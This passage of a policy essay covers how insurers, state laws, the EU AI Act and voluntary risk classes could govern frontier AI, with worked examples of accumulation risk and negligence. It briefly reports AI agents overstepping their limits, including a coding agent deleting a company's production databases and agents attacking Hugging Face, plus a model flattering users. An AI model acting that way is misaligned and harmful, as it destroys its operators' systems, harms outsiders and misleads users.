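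This method needs a known sequence of steps. For disasters that nobody has seen, Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters assign probabilities and costs to written scenarios. Probability theory requires the writers to describe each event precisely and to keep events from overlapping. If one scenario is an attack on a cloud provider and another is a hospital shutdown that might result from the same attack, adding their losses would count some of the damage twice. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include what might have prevented or limited the harm, so an insurer would know what controls to ask for.

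In their mathematical model, this process does better than relying on past events alone, but a model is weaker evidence than a trial with real underwriters. The best evidence that underwriters can make useful estimates from very little data comes from nuclear power. According to Trout and colleagues, by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. However, this is a single success, chosen by people who favour AI insurance, and the nuclear insurers had engineers who inspected the plants.

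### Accumulation

Accumulation is the risk that one shared cause will produce many insured losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each paying $5 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full loss in a given year.

If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million. The chance of more than 20 claims is less than 0.2%, so holding $100 million would almost always be enough. If instead every customer depends on the same AI model, and the only danger is that this model fails, the expected loss is still $50 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year the insurer owes $5 billion. Each policy has the same risk in both cases, so no classification of individual customers could reveal the difference.

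The AI market is closer to the second case than insurers would like. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through an online interface. A bad update can reach all of a provider's customers at once. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change within a week because users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. A court ruling could similarly make thousands of companies liable at once for a common practice.

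Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not handle thousands of claims from the failure of a single widely used model.

Most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and each provider runs several models that fail in different ways. These protections help more against an outage than against a subtle error, because a company won't switch to its backup until it notices something is wrong.

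An insurer can also limit how many of its customers rely on any one provider. If the 1,000 customers were spread evenly across five providers, a failure at one would cost $1 billion instead of $5 billion, although there would be five providers that could fail instead of one. To set such a limit, the insurer needs to know which models its customers use, and Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. A published risk class would be more useful to insurers if it came with an estimate of how many businesses depend on the model.

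For now, insurers mostly rely on low coverage limits and on exclusions for failures at the model's provider. These exclusions are hard to enforce. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, the fault could lie with the underlying model or with the company that set up the chatbot. To tell which, investigators might have to run the same prompts on the model alone, and they can do that only if the company kept its logs.

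The parties also have to agree on what counts as one loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. If one faulty dataset leads an AI agent to make 200 false statements about 200 people, a policy with a limit for each loss could pay out once or 200 times.

### The market in late 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times). Insurers have taken on this risk without classifying it or charging for it.

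Many are now securing the right to stop. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms for general liability policies:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
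| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing The Information, reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April.

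These figures count permissions and don't show how many policies now exclude AI. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far, and the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. But insurers can add an exclusion whenever a policy comes up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned leading insurers in October that excluding AI would increase disputes and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh represents the buyers, so its opposition is expected, but customers' ability to switch insurers is probably a stronger check on exclusions than the regulators have been.

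The exclusions do not distinguish between risk classes. CG 40 47 treats a chatbot that writes advertisements the same way as an agent built on a model in OpenAI's Critical class. An insurer using it has only two classes, generative AI and everything else, so a customer gains nothing by choosing a safer model.

Cyber insurers are moving the other way and adding wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. But insurance worth $5 million overall might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written with an intruder in mind. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases in nine seconds. No outsider broke in, so a policy that covers unauthorised access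 might not pay.

The Hugging Face attack was closer to what cyber insurers had in mind. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, suggests that a typical cyber policy could cover the victim of such an attack, because the wording requires unauthorised access, regardless of who or what gained it. The company whose agents did the damage is less well covered, because its own cyber policy won't automatically cover harm to others and its professional liability policy will usually require a claimant to show that the company itself did something wrong.

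The largest developers cannot buy enough cover at any price. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover if it existed. Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

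Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same. According to National Law Review, the company warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Anthropic also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The coverage limits insurers offer suggest that this warning is accurate, although companies have legal reasons to make the risks in a prospectus sound serious.

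Even policies written for AI may not cover the model a customer uses next year. Some cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. This exclusion could apply to almost any large language model, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what their models produce.

### What AIUC-1 certifies

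AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, shows how an insurer might sort AI customers more finely. A company can get its AI agent certified if it meets security, safety and reliability requirements and reaches set scores in standard tests, which it must repeat every quarter. To guard against invented facts, for example, AIUC-1 calls for filters that check answers against sources and for citations that users can see. Outside testers then measure how the agent performs.

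AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, which is about as often as a cyber risk class would need checking. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is revised every several years, sets no test scores, and does not mention invented facts. It is easier to keep up with and applies to many more kinds of AI, but an underwriter learns less from it about a particular agent.

AIUC-1 certifies a company's agent, not the frontier model it runs on, and has no requirements for model providers. A company could therefore earn a certificate for a customer service agent built on a model in the Critical class, and the certification would not assess whether that model could help someone attack a power grid.

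A certificate also shows only that its holder passed. In the $50 million example, customers with a 0.1% chance of disaster and customers with a 0.5% chance might both hold one, so an underwriter would need the test scores as well. Trout and colleagues imagine a combined score for AI agents, similar to the one American property insurers use for fire protection. The fire protection score rates each community from 0 to 105.5 on things like its fire engines, training and water supply, and a better rating brings lower premiums.

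AIUC has a conflict of interest because it both writes the standard and works in the insurance business the standard is meant to support. Looser requirements would bring in more customers but also more claims. The more of the cost of those claims AIUC bears itself, rather than other insurers, the more reason it has to keep the standard strict. Trout and colleagues disclose their connection to AIUC and mention some of the standard's drawbacks, including that it is burdensome and keeps changing. An independent comparison of claims from certified and uncertified agents would be more convincing than the disclosure or the standard's level of detail.

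### The case that insurers can improve safety

Supporters of AI insurance rely heavily on historical examples. In 1894, American property insurers who were worried about electrical fires helped found Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which writes safety standards and tests products against them. No law required manufacturers to follow UL's standards, but shops, buyers and insurers came to expect its mark. Electrical codes later required some products to be certified by an approved tester such as UL.

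A safety standard can become a requirement within a few years. In 1995, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when wiring starts to arc. It published a standard in late 1996, and the American electrical code required the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that such devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements to wiring and appliances may explain part of the drop.

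The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers founded in 1959, is an even closer match for voluntary risk classes. It crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to get better ones. This lets regulators raise the legal minimum, after which the institute makes its own tests harder. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.

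*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, makes the broader and less convincing claim that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. The institute didn't exist for more than half of that century, and roads, medicine and the law also improved. All three writers have ties to AIUC, two as founders.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two effects of insurance. It makes customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can also make customers more careful through inspections, policy conditions and prices. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger.

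Trout expects the most benefit where companies had poor incentives before they bought insurance. One reason for poor incentives is that a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 billion could cause a $20 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would save society an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the developer only $5 million, because the developer can lose at most $1 billion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to buy it.

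Now suppose the developer had to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer could check whether it had the safeguard. The safeguard would cut the premium by about $100 million, so the developer would buy it. With a $50 million policy, the safeguard would cut the premium by only about $250,000, which would barely change the developer's decision.

Small policies are therefore better suited to small companies. Trout also argues that insurers add less value when they cover accidents that harm a company's own customers, since customers can already punish a careless company by leaving. He thinks insurers could add more by covering catastrophes that harm outsiders, particularly in a young industry with optimistic founders racing for market share. He proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks only, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. He doubts that one would form unless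 the law required developers to buy such cover.

Trout also works for AIUC, though he says it did not pay for the research. His conclusion is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the current market, which mostly offers small policies for routine errors.

### Moral hazard, thin data and withdrawal

An insurer can control moral hazard only if it can see what its customers do. If the developer in the last example paid the same premium with or without the safeguard, buying the safeguard would save it nothing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers insurers' lack of information the most basic obstacle to AI insurance, because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability: those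 concerning the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and unequal information.

Linking premiums to risk classes could make the information developers report less reliable. A developer already has reasons to find that its model falls just below a threshold, and a premium that rises with the class would add another. The insurer could refuse to pay if the developer had misreported its tests, but it would have to prove the misreporting after the disaster.

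Insurance can also discourage people from putting problems in writing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have helped customers hide damaging information that might be used in court. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives for safety problems that staff had reported internally. Executives might then fix problems faster, or they might discourage such reports.

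Cyber insurance has had about 30 years to develop, and its record is mixed. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. That is encouraging, though more careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have done much to improve security. Criminals may even prefer insured victims, because those victims can afford to pay a ransom.

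Frontier AI developers' highest risk classes largely concern deliberate misuse, whereas UL and the IIHS dealt mainly with accidents. Unlike an electrical fault, a person misusing AI can look for ways around a safety standard. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

Underwriters will have to depend on current tests even if they have plenty of claims data, because past claims would be a poor guide to next year's models. This makes thin data a less decisive objection. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Martin Eling thinks insurers can cover some AI losses now, including operational errors with clear causes and limited costs. He thinks failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with no clear culprit, and extreme events with little history are much harder to insure.

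Insurers can also stop covering AI risks. CSIS argues that they are now regulating AI "by withdrawal", and that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. That may be true of a hospital or a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance, but the leading developers have kept building more powerful models with far less cover than they would like. Withdrawal therefore puts more pressure on companies that use AI than on those that create the hazard.

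### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that. Direct health losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. An insurer that covered a disaster on that scale would go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

Insurers could add to the damage from a disaster by suddenly withdrawing coverage afterward. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 2001, airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded planes and halted construction until the government stepped in. Companies that depend on AI agents could face a similar problem if insurers suddenly excluded AI from their policies.

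American nuclear insurance covers very large losses in layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. Under a similar arrangement for AI, developers would share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to check how the others classify their models. They also have the technical knowledge to do this, which most insurers lack. But there are only a few developers, they compete fiercely, and they might agree to classify one another's models too leniently.

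The harms that OpenAI's risk classes are based on can reach hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than private insurers will cover. Insurers will therefore have the least money at stake in the classes that matter most. They could still help reduce these risks by covering smaller losses with the same causes. An insurer that would lose $50 million if a model broke out of its test environment has a reason to inspect that environment, and the inspection might also prevent an escape that no insurer could afford.

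## How a voluntary class reaches licensing and law

An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous model, but it can't stop a developer from releasing it. A government can do so by requiring a licence, which is official permission to train or release a system. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective.

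Purchasing conditions and access terms also restrict models, but they reach fewer people. A purchasing condition, such as a hospital's requirement that any model it uses have an outside safety test, affects only companies that want to sell to that buyer. A developer's access terms limit who may use its model, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers. The developer can usually change these terms when it likes.

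A compulsory test works as a licence only if someone can act on the result. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, before releasing them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and CAISI can finish twelve evaluations on time. Eight models would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and CAISI could not block any of the other twelve, even after a bad result.

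ARI, an AI policy group, claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, American developers face a kind of licensing without published classes and cannot know in advance what criteria a model must meet to be released. But this claim comes from one group, which made it while promoting its own plan for federal law.

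Even without licensing, a voluntary class can have legal consequences in several ways. Suppose a developer's framework lets only customers with verified identities use models in its High cyber class. The developer puts a new model in that class but, hurrying to match a competitor, opens it to everyone. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer has broken its own rule, and the legal consequences depend on where it operates and what it has signed.

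### California enforces the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Large frontier developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must explain the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

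In the hospital case, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty because the developer did not comply with its own framework. The attorney general would not need to prove that High was the right class or that the missing identity checks caused the attack. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. A company that expects to earn more than that from an early release might accept the penalty.

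The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it had dropped the identity checks a week before the release, it would probably not have broken its framework.

Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, welcomed the bill because companies had often failed to keep voluntary commitments and it would make many of them mandatory. But the company decides which commitments to submit. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes. A developer therefore has a reason to put its firmest promises in the document that the state can't enforce.

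SB 53 could also bring in classes written by outside bodies. According to the Governor of California (2025), a framework must describe how the company has incorporated national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body published common risk classes, developers would have to explain how they had used them.

### The European Union starts with a class based on compute

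The EU's AI Act has its own risk class. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model to the class if its training compute is below the threshold.

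A developer can work out when its model will enter this class. A model trained on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. The same cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. That is the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall in the European class but outside the American bill.

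The Act uses compute, a poor guide to a model's danger, only to decide which developers have extra duties. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the details come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define their own measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

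If the developer in the hospital case had signed the code, the Commission could treat the broken promise as evidence that the developer had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. It would be a weak defence for the developer to reply that its framework mentioned "customers" and the criminal was only on a free trial. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that, under the code, commitments should be interpreted by their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

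The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it has met them.

### Illinois requires an audit, and California recognises auditors

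*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 relies mostly on trust, but Illinois added verification with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

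In the hospital case, an auditor could sample accounts, find some with no identity checks, and report that the developer had not followed its framework. The state's attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. The hospital could not sue under the Act.

An annual audit may come many months after the release, and a cyber class probably stays accurate for only about three to seven months, so the auditor would often be checking the developer against the rules for a class that no longer fitted the model. If the developer had wrongly put the model below High, its framework would not require identity checks, so the auditor might find nothing wrong.

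California chose to recognise AI verifiers without requiring anyone to use them. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". To qualify, a verifier must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

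Even if the developer had hired a recognised verifier who found the identity checks inadequate, SB 813 would not have stopped the release. The law does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone later sues over harm from the model, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

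An early version of the bill went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A court would have assumed reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that assumption. Legislators were right to remove the presumption, because it could have protected a developer whose model had passed a bad test.

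The final law lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a lenient verifier may still get more work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't simply choose the most lenient.

### Courts and buyers can use a class without a new law

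The hospital could also sue for negligence, which means arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a simple test. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose identity checks cost $2 million a year and would have cut the yearly chance of a $100 million attack from 5% to 1%. The checks would have prevented an expected loss of $4 million a year, so a careful company would have paid for them.

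Courts rarely have numbers this good, but the developer put the model in its High class, so it can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a serious attack. In its framework, the developer also identified a precaution that it considered reasonable. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and that identity checks would probably have stopped this criminal, and both could be difficult.

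A developer could try to defend itself by showing that its competitors used the same classes and precautions. This would be evidence of reasonable care, but the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a court could still find the industry's standard too low. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they might have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution.

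If courts treated every broken promise as negligence, developers would have a reason to make vaguer promises. American courts often avoid this by admitting a company's internal rules as evidence without making them the legal standard. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company that adopts a demanding rule should not automatically face more liability than one with no rule.

Buyers can use a contract instead. A bank could buy access to the model on condition that the developer follows its framework for High models, and could end the contract or claim damages if it doesn't. The contract would not help the hospital unless it was also a customer. Large buyers can still influence a whole industry. American federal agencies, for instance, buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that sorts systems into Low, Moderate and High impact and sets security controls for each. The government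 started it in 2011 as a purchasing policy, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

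The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. If the developer in the hospital case had signed it, the government could publicly criticise the company but could not fine it for breaking the accord. The accord's provision for an external auditor is also a voluntary commitment, whereas large developers in Illinois must accept audits by law.

Consumer law can sometimes make public promises enforceable. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission began to act against websites that broke their privacy policies, because it regarded the false promises as deceptive. It might try the same with a company that advertised compliance with the accord and then ignored it. But the commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult when the commitment is a vague one about internal controls.

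### How laboratory biosafety levels gained force

Biology has long used non-binding classes. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from basic hygiene at level 1 to sealed suits or cabinets at level 4. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on these levels.

Biosafety levels grew out of scientists' worries about their own experiments. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines with four levels of physical containment. In 1984, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a broader laboratory safety manual, which set out the four biosafety levels and is still advisory.

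The NIH guidelines gained force mainly through conditions on funding. An institution that receives any NIH funding for this kind of research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects with other funders. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or end the funding. The institution must also have a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside. A researcher who breaks the rules may therefore put far more than one grant at risk and have to answer to the institution for it.

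In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all laboratories in the city, including private ones. Under a 2002 law, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government and write a biosafety plan. Under the regulations, they should consider the advisory manual when writing the plan.

But coverage remained incomplete. In the late 1970s Congress considered several bills to extend the DNA rules to private companies but passed none. Many companies with no relevant federal funding followed the guidelines voluntarily, but NIH had no grant to withdraw from those that refused. The select agent rules also miss some hazardous work. For example, work with cultures of tuberculosis bacteria generally requires level 3 precautions, but the bacteria aren't select agents. In 2007 the Government Accountability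 Office, which investigates for Congress, found that no federal agency knew how many level 3 and 4 laboratories the country had.

In December 2022, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed private laboratory with containers labelled as holding infectious agents. No funder or regulator had known the laboratory was there, so nobody had been checking its biosafety level.

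The biosafety precedent suggests that advisory classes can spread widely, but it is less encouraging for frontier AI. Biosafety levels worked best where one public body funded much of the research. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so the leading developers more closely resemble the private companies that the NIH rules could not reach. A voluntary AI classification would need a different source of pressure, such as conditions on government contracts or on access to large computing clusters.

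The biologists' rules also show an advantage of waiting to legislate. From 1978, NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines several times as evidence grew that many experiments were safer than feared. Congress would probably have been slower to loosen a law. For AI, the rules may need to be tightened instead, and companies will be less eager for that.

### The case for starting with voluntary classes

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, compares early safety frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company can try out and improve. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods, while detailed regulation of poorly understood risks could be badly designed. Rather than complain about a lack of rigour, he would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open.

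This was a fair standard for a first attempt. It has become less favorable to the companies over time, because some frameworks are now three years old and still don't define important terms such as "sufficiently minimize". Frequent revision is also good only if it improves the frameworks.

Speed is a stronger reason. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split it into 11 bills and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. OpenAI had meanwhile classified Astra in 25 days. In September, Amodei argued that companies should set standards together while legislators worked, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

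Voluntary frameworks have also given legislators something to copy. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois now share a core template. For risk classes, the similarities seem more important than the differences, because a developer can describe its thresholds in much the same document in all three states, though Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork.

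OpenAI hopes that this process will reach Congress. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global policy work, calls it "reverse federalism" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, in which states adopt common safeguards, these become a national baseline in practice, and Congress then writes them into law. Lehane also wants mandatory federal rules, with industry standards complementing them. Illinois has prepared for federal rules to take over. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can designate federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, and a developer that meets those would satisfy the matching Illinois duties.

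### Delay, capture and early mistakes

There is so far only limited support for critics' worry that voluntary classes will persuade legislators to wait. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, California made frameworks compulsory two years later, and Illinois added audits about nine months after that.

Voluntary frameworks may have made the laws weaker. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader California AI safety bill in 2024, and SB 53 deliberately avoided the "kill switch" mandates he had rejected, according to Biometric Update. Because developers already had frameworks, California could ask them for something they were largely doing. Legislators might plausibly have passed a tougher law without that easier option, though nobody can know.

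Disputes over state laws seem to have delayed Congress more than faith in voluntary classes has. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan said in November that a revised version would let stronger state laws survive. This would help keep the federal classes from becoming the maximum standard.

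The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks but describes the timing as uncertain under divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Capture, in which a regulated industry gains too much influence over its own rules, is a more serious problem than delay. Under SB 53, the developer writes the thresholds and the state penalises it for breaking them, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Officials need the engineers' knowledge, but people whose employers would not have to pay for stricter thresholds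 should make the final decision on them.

Early mistakes can also spread from one law to the next. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the same thresholds in the June draft of the federal law. The thresholds may be good, but each legislature that copies them makes them harder to change. Similarly, American building codes kept using numbered earthquake zones for 28 years after government scientists stopped issuing them.

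An expiry clause is one remedy. Most of the safety duties in the June draft would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would force legislators to revisit the law, but three years is five to twelve times as long as a cyber class is likely to stay accurate. If Congress were deadlocked when the clause took effect, the audits would end along with the outdated thresholds.

It would be better to make the duty to test, classify and protect models permanent and let only the numerical thresholds expire. A public agency would set the thresholds and have to review them every few months. If it missed a deadline, the old thresholds would stay in force until it finished the review. Developers and outside researchers could propose changes, as engineers do for building codes, but the agency would have to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Public control of the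 thresholds would make industry capture more visible, though an underfunded agency might still accept whatever the companies proposed.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay in which he also announced Anthropic's own precautions, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details:

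| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators can block training, internal use or release |
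| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access like an employee's, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

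The power to block a model would turn capability classes into something close to licensing. A developer's if-then commitment would become a legal condition, and a qualified agency such as CAISI, rather than the developer, would set the thresholds. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power but proposes no threshold values.

In June he had already argued that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay would extend that power to training and internal use. This is a substantial change because a model can steal data or attack other systems before any customer has used it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

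Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He thinks complying with that law should not protect a company from liability for carelessness, and thezvi strongly agrees. A developer could then meet every official threshold and still lose the hospital's lawsuit, so it would have a reason to address dangers the thresholds missed.

Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a developer that waits 90 days loses about 45 days of progress, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait would delay progress without permanently limiting its speed. Yoon's claim may still go too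 far, since an agency could extend the wait or block the model, depending on thresholds that nobody has written.

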